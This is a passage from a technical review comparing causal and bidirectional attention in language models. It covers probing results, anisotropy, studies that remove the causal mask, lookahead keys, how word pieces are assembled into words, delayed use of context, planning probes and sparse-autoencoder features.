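Masked prediction with the causal mask removed lowered nine of the ten scores, all except Llama 2's on Word-in-Context. The telicity results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that early words mainly lack later context. Whether an event has an end point often depends on the verb's object, which in English usually follows the verb. Unmodified Llama 2 had no access to the object, yet it scored slightly higher than BERT, and it lost more than ten points when the object became visible.

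The table also gives the figures behind the earlier finding that unmodified Llama matches BERT on the two kinds of rating. Sheared-Llama's correlations for concreteness match BERT-large's to four decimal places although their prediction errors differ, which suggests a copying mistake. A simpler linear probe also supports the finding, with results of 0.78 for unmodified Sheared-Llama, 0.75 for BERT-large and 0.70 for BERT-base. Feng and colleagues see these results as evidence against the claim that left-to-right models represent word meaning poorly, and they are right as far as these ratings are concerned.

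On Word-in-Context, which depends more directly on word sense, BERT-large keeps the highest score. With only 280 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the small differences mean little. Using the last layer also puts the unmodified models at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues, using another set of pairs from the same benchmark, got 63.6% from layer 11 of Llama 2, ten points more than Feng and colleagues got from the last layer.

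In the Llama 2 rows, the LLM2Vec versions start from the chat model, whereas the unmodified baseline is the base model. This mismatch could explain some of the steep fall in concreteness, from 0.78 to 0.46. Sheared-Llama doesn't have this mismatch, and its scores fall less. The two rating tasks also have only 87 and 90 test items.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

Removing the mask also changed how the vectors lie in space. In many language models, the vectors of unrelated words point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. It arises when vectors have a large part in common. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of $9/(9+1)=0.9$, however different the words are.

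Feng and colleagues measured the average similarity between randomly chosen words at each layer. They expected it to fall when they removed the mask, because earlier work had found bidirectional models less anisotropic than left-to-right ones.

Their paper contradicts itself about the outcome. The introduction says anisotropy gets worse in all layers, but the conclusion says bidirectional attention increases "isotropy". The introduction is right, and "isotropy" is almost certainly a slip for "anisotropy". As the paper describes the plotted results, unmasked Sheared-Llama has a higher average similarity than the original at every layer. The conclusion also infers that the problem isn't inherently tied to unidirectional attention, which makes sense only if anisotropy rose when the mask was removed.

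Supervised contrastive training increased anisotropy further, while unsupervised training reduced it, especially in the later layers. The supervised models still did best on most of the probing tasks. A probe can cancel a component that all the vectors share by adjusting the constant $b$ in its formula, so anisotropy need not reduce the information available to it. Feng and colleagues recommend the unsupervised version for anyone who compares vectors by cosine similarity alone. Their Word-in-Context results give this little support, because the supervised versions scored about two points higher with both models.

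The vectors of words from the same sentence also grew more alike in the deeper layers of the unmasked model, both before and after supervised contrastive training. Some convergence is expected if every word's vector moves towards a description of the sentence.

### Why studies disagree about removing the mask

The evidence is mixed on whether removing the mask helps with tasks about whole texts. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) found that it does. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on the GLUE tests with and without the mask, and call the unmasked version Gemma Encoder. They did no training on masked prediction, so the model had to adjust to working without the mask while it learned each task.

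Without the mask, the 2-billion-parameter model scored an average of 89.4 and the 9-billion-parameter model 90.9. With the mask, averaging the hidden states of all tokens gave only 84.5 and 87.5, but using the last token alone gave 88.6 and 90.4. Most of the apparent benefit of removing the mask disappears when the masked model uses the last token, which can attend to the whole text. When the unmasked model also uses the last token, its advantage is 0.5 points at both sizes. More than half of the larger model's advantage comes from RTE, a 277-example test of whether one sentence follows from another.

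Suganthan and colleagues take the gain as evidence that access to context on both sides helps even a model that was trained with a causal mask and has little data to adapt with. Artetxe and colleagues' small model lost nearly eight points after the same change. The Gemma models are at least 16 times as large, which may make the adjustment easier, though nobody has tested this directly.

*Causal2Vec* reports the opposite result for text vectors. It compares several base models on 30 datasets after the same contrastive training with and without the mask. Removing the mask lowered the average score for most of the models, with Mistral 7B the exception. The paper attributes the losses to a mismatch between the attention a model was originally trained with and the attention it uses once the mask is removed, and suggests that something unusual in Mistral's original training may have spared it.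 LLM2Vec includes masked prediction to repair this mismatch, but the comparison apparently left that step out.

In the same paper, removing the mask from the finished system, which puts a summary of the text at the start, lowered the scores by 0.08 to 0.32 points. The summary already supplies some later context, so removing the mask adds less. The summary accounts for only part of the system's improvement. On Sheared-Llama, adding it raised the average from 61.81 to 62.19, and using its final hidden state together with that of the last token raised the average to 62.83.

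The causal version has its largest advantage in *Learn Before Represent* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which adapts models to specialist fields such as medicine. The researchers insert a few extra tokens between a question and its answer and stop the answer from attending to the question. The model can then produce the answer only if it compresses the question into those tokens. Next, they train the model contrastively, using the last of the extra tokens as the text's vector. When they removed the causal mask for this second stage, the retrieval score fell from 75.59 to 64.35, but after ordinary training on questions and answers, the two versions scored almost the same.

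Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model learned to compress text under a causal mask, and removing the mask disrupts this. The other is that bidirectional attention lets the model match words shallowly, whereas a causal mask forces it to use what it learned in training. They did not test the two explanations separately.

The 11-point gap may be a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, 75.59 and 64.35 appear as two measures of a single model, the one with contrastive training only. The first is recall, the share of queries for which the model finds the right passage among its top ten results, and the second scores how highly it ranks that passage. The full method's ranking score on the medical data is 89.85, far above both numbers. Until someone repeats the comparison, the near tie is the safer result to rely on.

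The table puts the comparisons side by side. The scales differ between studies, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

| Study and model | With the causal mask | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suganthan and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, last token | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Suganthan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, last token | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| *Causal2Vec*, Sheared-Llama 1.3B | 62.83 | 62.52 |
| *Causal2Vec*, Llama 2 7B | 64.62 | 64.30 |
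| *Causal2Vec*, Mistral 7B | 65.85 | 65.77 |
| Liang and colleagues, ordinary training | 54.91 | 55.04 |
| Liang and colleagues, extra tokens (doubtful) | 75.59 | 64.35 |

Apart from the doubtful row, no difference exceeds half a point. In all these comparisons, the vector comes at least partly from the end of the text, where a causal mask hides nothing. Removing the mask can therefore help only indirectly, by improving the hidden states at earlier words, and the disruption to the trained weights can cancel that benefit. The net effect should depend on how much further training the model gets. *Causal2Vec* trained its models for only 1,000 or 2,000 steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights, whereas Ettin's largest left-to-right model nearly matched its bidirectional counterpart in retrieval after 50 billion tokens of masked training.

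### Missing context in the first patch of an image

The effect of missing context is easier to see if the answer comes from the early position itself. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) measured it in models that answer questions about pictures. An image encoder cuts the picture into 576 square patches and turns each into a vector. A 7-billion-parameter language model then processes these vectors like tokens, row by row from the top left. Under a causal mask, the first patch cannot draw on any other patch inside the language model, while the last can draw on all of them.

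The researchers trained one version with the ordinary causal mask and one in which image patches could attend to one another in both directions. Text stayed under the causal mask in both, so the model could still write its answers token by token. Both versions used the same language model, already trained left to right on text, and the same data, which consisted of 558,000 captioned images followed by 665,000 instruction examples. They used a linear probe to predict from each patch's hidden state which of 150 categories the patch showed, such as wall, floor or ceiling.

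At the first patch, accuracy was 14.35 points higher without the mask. Wu and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 23.2%, which implies a rise from about 62% to about 76%. The advantage shrank over the following patches, apparently because the model needs only a modest number of neighbours to work out most of what the surroundings can contribute.

Even under the mask, the first patch had some context, because this type of image encoder lets every patch draw on the whole picture before the language model begins. The gap therefore measures only what attention inside the language model adds.

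Wu and colleagues also examined pictures in which the model mistook parts of a ceiling for sky. When they blocked all attention to the correctly labelled patches, more of the errors persisted. Blocking attention to the wrongly labelled patches instead led to faster correction. These are selected examples, but they fit the idea that the model corrects a patch's label by attending to other patches.

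A gain of 14 points on one patch in 576 raises the average accuracy by only about 0.025 points. Accordingly, removing the mask raised the overall score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, by just 0.42 points with this image encoder, CLIP, and by 0.32 with another, DINOv2. With a third, SigLIP, the score rose from 35.39 to 41.26. A few early patches with little context can hardly account for a gain that large. The causal mask seems to have had a broader effect with SigLIP, whose score peaked at layer 12 and then declined with the mask, but kept improving up to the last layer without it.

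Image patches stand to gain more from removing the mask than words do, because a blank pale square could be ceiling, wall or sky, while many words mean much the same whatever follows them. The closest equivalent in text to such a patch is an ambiguous word at the start.

### Keys that change as the text grows

A model that writes text needs the mask to be able to reuse its stored keys and values. The attention mechanism of Song and colleagues, called CASTLE, relaxes the restriction only for keys. Each earlier token has an ordinary key, which never changes, and a "lookahead key", which takes in the tokens that have arrived since. After $t$ tokens, the lookahead key of token $s$ is

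$$u_s^{(t)}=\sum_{j=s+1}^{t}\sigma\!\left(\frac{q'_s\cdot k'_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v'_j,$$

where the primes mark a separate set of learned queries, keys and values. The function $\sigma$ gives each later token its own weight between 0 and 1. Softmax weights have to add up to one, but these can all be close to zero if nothing relevant has followed. In "the bank of the river", the lookahead key of "bank" is a sum of three terms by the end, for "of", "the" and "river".

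Each new token adds one term to each existing sum, so the model doesn't need to recompute the old terms. The work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, as with ordinary attention, but the model has to store four vectors per token in each head instead of two.

When the model processes token $t$, the weight that it gives to token $s$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}-\operatorname{SiLU}\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot u_s^{(t)}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right),\qquad \operatorname{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x).$$

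SiLU has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.28. A lookahead key can therefore multiply a token's weight, before the softmax divides by the total, by at most $e^{0.28}\approx1.32$, but it can shrink the weight almost to zero. So it mostly reduces the weight of earlier tokens in light of later ones. Song and colleagues suspect this is why SiLU made training stable, since many earlier tokens become noise as a text goes on.

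The values stay fixed. Once "river" has appeared, the model can attend more or less to "bank", but the vector it receives from "bank" is still computed without "river". The hidden state at "bank" does not change either, so a probe there still could not distinguish the two senses. Song and colleagues think updating the values might also help, but leave an efficient method to future work.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch on 50 billion tokens. Each has about as many parameters as the ordinary model next to it in the table. The table gives perplexity on new text (lower is better) and average accuracy on eight benchmarks with five solved examples in the prompt.

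| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, lookahead | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 billion | 16.41 | 16.32 | 42.6 | 42.9 |
| 0.35 billion | 14.00 | 13.67 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| 0.75 billion | 12.27 | 11.84 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.31 | 10.92 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

The perplexity gains are small but consistent, and the smallest model benefits least. Song and colleagues suggest that it lacks the capacity to use the extra context. Results on individual benchmarks vary more. For example, the 0.75-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, dropped from 59.2% to 51.0%.

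In a second version, each lookahead key uses only a limited window of the tokens that follow. This version did as well as the full one, with a perplexity of 10.90 at the largest size. Most of the useful later context must therefore lie within that window, as the tests with partial sentences also suggested.

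## Where left-to-right models store the meaning instead

An ordinary left-to-right model can represent the riverside sense in "the bank of the river" only at "river" or later. Researchers have looked inside trained models to find where such combined meanings form and how later positions use them. The simplest case is a single word that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

### Words in several pieces

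Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In a given context, the hidden state at "n" is the same for every word that starts with that piece, and only the state at "astern" can draw on all four. Names of several words work the same way. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Space", which could begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station". A model can't connect it with Seattle, where the Space Needle stands, until it reaches "Needle". When the first pieces leave little doubt about the rest, the model may already represent the full name, as with the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff".

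Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the hidden state at the last piece represents the whole word. They took that state from Llama 2 7B and inserted it in place of the word in a new prompt to repeat a word twice. They counted a word as decoded if the model wrote out every piece of it. States from layers 5 to 7 passed this test for 64% of the words. Most words became decodable after three to five layers, but some needed as many as 15.

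For 23% of the words, no layer worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored representation of these words. But as with a failed probe, the state at the last piece might still represent the word's meaning, either without allowing the model to spell out the word or in a form the model can't use at the start of a new prompt.

The same researchers also compared real words with nonsense words made by shuffling the pieces of real ones. At layer 13, a simple classifier told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy from the hidden state of the last piece. Its accuracy was only 61% from the second-to-last piece, because a word and a nonsense word that differ only in their last piece have identical hidden states at every earlier piece.

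As a representation of the whole word forms, information about its separate tokens fades. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify a token and its neighbours from the token's hidden state. At the last token of a split word or a name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers. In "Star Wars", for example, both tokens became hard to identify from the state at "Wars", but accuracy did not drop this way at "Star". The drop happens much earlier than the loss of information about the current word in the higher layers, where the model turns to predicting the next one.

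Feucht and colleagues interpret the fading as a by-product of forming a representation of the whole. Later layers may still hold the pieces in a form that the linear probes miss. The fading is also an unreliable sign of a whole word. When the researchers used it to search Wikipedia articles for the units that Llama 2 treats as words, only 44.9% of the sequences they found were split words or names, and the search missed the great majority of the split words in the text.

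### Attention gathers the pieces and the feedforward network combines them

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced where Llama 2 7B assembles words to particular parts of the model. They artificially split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, so that they could compare each split word with its intact token. If the model assembles "po" and "or" into "poor", the hidden state at "or" should end up close to the state for the intact token. Near the top of the network, the two states had a cosine similarity of 0.91. For "err" and "or", the similarity with the intact "error" was only 0.48.

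Both words end in the same piece, so the difference between the two runs at "or" can come only from what attention brings in from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component at any layer. (They count from zero, so layer 1 is the second of 32.)

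They then reversed the design with pairs that share the first piece, such as "fo" with "lder" and "fo" with "od". Attention has almost the same information to bring in for both words, and copying its output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the layer's feedforward network closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the first piece to the last one, and the feedforward network combines it with the information already there.

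Ordinary neighbouring words depend much less on this step. When Busigin and Pinter ran the same kind of test on phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention output of layer 1 closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Words split into more pieces take more layers to combine. Two pieces came together by layer 2 and six by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along. The same two steps occurred in all twelve models they tested. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten layers, and most of the others took five or fewer.

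These layers are somewhat earlier than the three to five that Kaplan and colleagues needed, but the two methods measure different things. Patching locates where the information arrives, while decoding works only once the result resembles something the model can use as a word.

Kaplan and colleagues disagree with Busigin and Pinter about what the feedforward network does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word. When they removed the few feedforward updates that matched the whole word, the share of artificially split words that were successfully decoded fell from 85% to 18%. The model's accuracy in naming the capitals of countries with split names fell from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed random updates. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the feedforward output up and down and found that the quality of the assembled word changed smoothly, which they take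 to rule out a look-up of separate entries. However, a smooth average over many words could hide abrupt changes in individual ones.

Busigin and Pinter's method can't test words that the tokenizer always splits, such as rare names and technical terms, because they have no intact version to compare with. Assembling a word from its pieces arguably matters most for these words.

### What the word's own position can still hold

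Unlike the position of a word piece, the position of a whole word often holds much information about how the writer used it. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, in six left-to-right models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They averaged each word's hidden states separately over its noun uses and its verb uses. They then split these averages into a part that belongs to the word in all its uses, a part common to all nouns or all verbs, and a remainder specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb.

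The remainder made up under 1% of the total in the embeddings and grew with depth to between 10% and 24%. In the two largest models, the researchers removed the difference that all nouns and verbs share and trained a probe on what was left. The probe still distinguished the noun and verb uses of the same word with 90% and 94% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A similar probe distinguished nouns used as subjects from the same nouns used as objects with 80% and 84% accuracy.

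All six models have a causal mask, so these differences can come only from the word itself and its earlier context. That context is often enough to tell a word's uses apart, as in "a walk" and "to walk". The study has no bidirectional model for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much later words would add.

### Context that arrives too late

A model may fail to use a word's context even when the mask hides nothing relevant. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) gives an example in which a user told Google's Gemini that John was going fishing and had walked over to the bank. Gemini correctly answered that there was water there. The user then said that John had no cash and asked whether he could make an ATM transaction at this bank, and Gemini said he could.

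To study such errors, Lepori and colleagues wrote prompts for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each prompt contains a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod", then a sentence with an ambiguous word, such as "I see a bank", and then a yes-or-no question about that word. Up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia appear before or after the cue. Every cue comes with two questions, one about whether the bank is a geographical feature and one about whether it is a financial institution. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so always answering "yes" scores zero and random guessing scores 25%.

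The set covers 20 ambiguous words, each with two cues and three random selections of distracting sentences, which makes 120 pairs of questions. Two further sets test other kinds of context. One uses prompts in which a country has renamed its capital, and the other uses prompts that include a clue to someone's gender, such as a soldier being somebody's grandmother. Gemma's accuracy was close to the maximum without distracting sentences, but fell sharply on all three sets as their number increased.

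Lepori and colleagues explain the errors as a race between two processes. The hidden state at "bank" is updated with information from the cue while the tokens of the question are updated with information from "bank". At each layer, attention can use only what the layer below produced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the state at "bank" begins to reflect the fishing rod at layer 18, but the question draws on "bank" mainly in layers 10 to 16. The model then represents the right sense at "bank", but the answer depends on states from earlier layers, where the sense was still unsettled.

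Several measurements suggest that information from "bank" reaches the question only within a limited range of layers. Attention from later tokens to the ambiguous word was strongest in the middle layers. The model's eventual answer became readable at the last position around layer 20, about halfway up. Blocking attention to the cue in five layers at a time lowered accuracy only when those layers were in the first half of the network. Blocking attention to the distracting sentences raised accuracy, again only in the first half.

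Blocking the cue also cuts the question off from it, however, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the information has to pass through "bank". Patching gives better evidence. For these tests, Lepori and colleagues chose a number of distractors and a cue position that brought accuracy close to 50%, and changed only the hidden state at the ambiguous word:

- Replacing it with the state from a prompt without distracting sentences raised accuracy.
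- Copying it from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same prompt also raised accuracy. This makes the settled sense available to the question sooner.
- Copying it in the same way and then holding it fixed up to the layer it came from gave a similar gain. The benefit therefore doesn't come from processing the state a second time.

The researchers counted a pair of questions as solved if any of the layer combinations they tried gave both correct answers. This rule is generous, but random changes to the hidden state helped only slightly under the same rule, even with many attempts per pair.

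The researchers also inserted Gemma's state at the ambiguous word into a prompt that led the model to describe the word's meaning. When there were distracting sentences, the descriptions first gave the right sense at a later layer. But timing doesn't explain every error. Among the questions that Gemma answered wrongly, some words never received a correct description at any layer, so the model may have failed to settle the sense at all.

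In these prompts the cue comes before "bank", so the causal mask allows the hidden state at "bank" to reflect it, and the study isn't evidence that missing later context causes errors. It shows that context must be visible at a word and also reach its hidden state in an early enough layer for other positions to use the result. Bidirectional models have the same requirement, because their layers also run in a fixed order. Removing the mask would let "bank" draw on a later cue, but this wouldn't help if the position producing the answer had already used the information from "bank" in an earlier layer.

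If the cue follows "bank", a left-to-right model has to form the riverside sense at the cue or in the question. That leaves fewer layers for the remaining steps than if "bank" had been clear from the start. Lepori and colleagues suggest adding connections that carry the upper-layer states of earlier tokens into the lower layers of later ones. Their patches are impractical as a remedy because they require knowing in advance which word and which layers to change.

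### Preparing for later positions

Because later positions draw on the hidden state at "bank", training could lead a model to compute information there that helps only with later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that whatever helps with the immediate prediction also happens to help with later ones.

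To tell the two apart, they changed what training rewards. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the weights as position $i$ uses them. The signal that adjusts the weights is then

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ train a position to make its own prediction, and those with $j>i$ train it to help later positions. Wu and colleagues removed the $j>i$ terms, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still attend to earlier ones, but earlier positions are no longer trained to help them. If ordinary training gives much better results, the model must have been relying on information that earlier positions computed specifically for later ones.

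They first built a task that calls for preparation. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1, and it has to output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n.$$

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, but requires the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ therefore helps with later answers, but not with the answer at $n$. Two-layer transformers with ordinary training did this, and a linear probe could read the sine from the hidden state after the first layer. Their error, adjusted for how often the switch was on, was below 0.1 in every version of the task. With myopic training, it was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

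In small models such as GPT-2, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching on ordinary language, so the information that later positions use is mostly a by-product of predicting the next token. Pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. Either way, the state at "bank" can contain information, such as the word's possible senses, that helps the model work out the right sense at "river".

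### How far ahead predictions reach

A hidden state can also contain predictions of words beyond the next one, but in ordinary text these extend only a few words ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the tokens that three models would generate after passages from a large text collection. Accuracy fell with each step ahead, and by the eighth token the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token was. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similarly steep fall with distance when models generate random samples.

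Models encode more about words further ahead when the text has to rhyme. Ma and Rui had models complete couplets that begin with a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later, far better than probes predicted tokens at that distance in ordinary text. The effect was clearest in the larger models of the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

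A probe may be able to predict a future word even if the model isn't planning for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, yet the task requires no planning. They propose a stricter definition of planning, in which an internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

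Qwen 3 14B met this standard over a very short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", its features for "accountant" are already active at "is", before it writes the article. These features raise the probability of "an" over "a", and switching such features off made "an" less likely in sentences where it was correct. In couplets, the same model usually found a rhyme but showed little sign of adapting the rest of the line to fit the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

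Ma and Rui tested larger models by replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the second lines then ended in the new rhyme, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost no second lines took the new rhyme, although probes could detect the rhyme at the line break in those models too. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the state at the last word of the first line. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model uses what it encodes at the line break.

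In these experiments the model writes the ending, so its hidden states can help determine what comes next. When the model reads someone else's text, its prediction can't replace the words that actually follow, as the earlier calculation for "bank" showed. The features for "accountant" would be just as active at "is" even if the text continued with "a bookkeeper".

### Which words can explain a feature

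The features for "accountant" come from transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state $x$ and computes

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_Ex+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_Df+b_D.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$, often more than 16,000, but training keeps all but a few of them at zero for any given token while making $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, which "fires" when it is above zero. The matching column of $W_D$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

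Features come without names, so researchers usually label one by collecting the passages in which it fires most strongly and looking for what they have in common. The attention mask matters when interpreting these passages, because the words after a token can cause a feature to fire there in a bidirectional model but not in a left-to-right one.

Suppose a feature in a left-to-right model fires on "bank" in ten passages, nine of which continue with "of the river". Cutting each passage off right after "bank" leaves the activation exactly the same, so the cause must be "bank" itself or something before it, perhaps a mention of boats or fishing. The continuation therefore doesn't justify labeling the feature "the bank of a river". In a bidirectional model, the same cut might switch the feature off, and then that label could be right.

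In a left-to-right model, the later words may still show what the feature predicts. If nine passages in ten go on to mention a river, the text before "bank" probably made a river likely. A safer label would be "earlier context suggests a riverbank". A researcher can check this label by looking at which words the feature makes more probable, as Hanna and Ameisen did alongside the example passages, or by changing the feature's activation and seeing how the model's output changes.

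A feature's label can be wrong even if it scores well on an automatic test. In one common test, a language model writes a description from the example passages, and another uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. A description that wrongly attributes the activation to the words after "bank" could score well, because those words tend to occur in the same passages as the real cause. Changing only those words would expose the mistake, because the feature's activation on "bank" would stay the same.

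The real cause may also lie much earlier in the text. Standard sparse autoencoders process each token's hidden state separately, but that state already reflects the earlier context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that after a feature fires in a left-to-right model, later hidden states still point partly in its direction. The effect lasted longer in natural documents than in texts made of sentences from unrelated documents, so it depends at least partly on a continuing topic.

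Their version of the autoencoder gives each feature $j$ a memory, which it updates at every token:

$$m_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j\,m_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the new activation and $\lambda_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The old memory halves after one token when $\lambda_j=0.5$, and after about 69 tokens when $\lambda_j=0.99$. Most features were short-lived, but the slowest ones held information about the subject of the text. Someone who labels such a feature from a few words on either side of a token may include later words that can't have caused the activation and miss the earlier words that did.

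### Sparse autoencoders on models that attend in both directions

Most work with sparse autoencoders concerns left-to-right models. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two diffusion language models, Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B, which attend in both directions and fill in placeholders over several steps. They trained separate autoencoders for positions holding placeholders and positions holding visible words. For comparison, they also trained autoencoders of the same size on two left-to-right models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B.

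Replacing a layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions revealed the first difference. This normally makes a left-to-right model's predictions worse, because the reconstruction loses some information, but in the early layers of the diffusion models it sometimes improved predictions. The reconstruction may filter out disturbances that the placeholders cause, but the experiment doesn't test this. The two kinds of model also have different prediction tasks.

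Wang and colleagues also strengthened individual features during generation to push the text towards a concept, and scored the results for both the concept and fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream's best score was 0.38 and Qwen's was −0.02, but at a middle layer Qwen was slightly ahead, with 0.14 to Dream's 0.11. Dream's advantage in the deep layers may have little to do with attention in both directions, because the researchers could reapply the change at each of the diffusion model's 30 steps, including to text already filled in.

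The most relevant experiment tracked Dream's features as it solved 800 mathematical word problems, filling in one token at each of 128 steps. When the model filled in the tokens it was most confident about first, features in its deep layers kept changing at positions whose tokens were already fixed. This can't happen in a left-to-right model. Filling in the tokens in random order led to smaller changes and 8% correct answers, compared with 56% and 59% when the order was based on either of two measures of confidence.

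Wang and colleagues take the continuing changes as a sign of bidirectional attention. But a diffusion model can fill in tokens on either side of a fixed one, and the study didn't separate the effects of the two sides. A feature at "bank" might change because "river" has appeared after it or because "fishing" has appeared before it. The researchers also didn't test how often the words after a token cause a feature to fire there, which someone labelling the features would need to know.

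The study also doesn't cover encoder-only models such as BERT, and its results may not carry over to them. BERT's training hides a fixed 15% of the tokens, whereas a diffusion model trains on texts with anything from a few to nearly all of their tokens hidden. The matched Ettin models would allow a direct comparison. Researchers could train the same kind of autoencoder on both members of a pair, collect the strongest examples for each feature, and then replace the words before or after the token on which it fires. Replacing the later words cannot change the feature's activation in the left-to-right model, but the size of the change in its bidirectional partner would show how much that model's features depend on later context.
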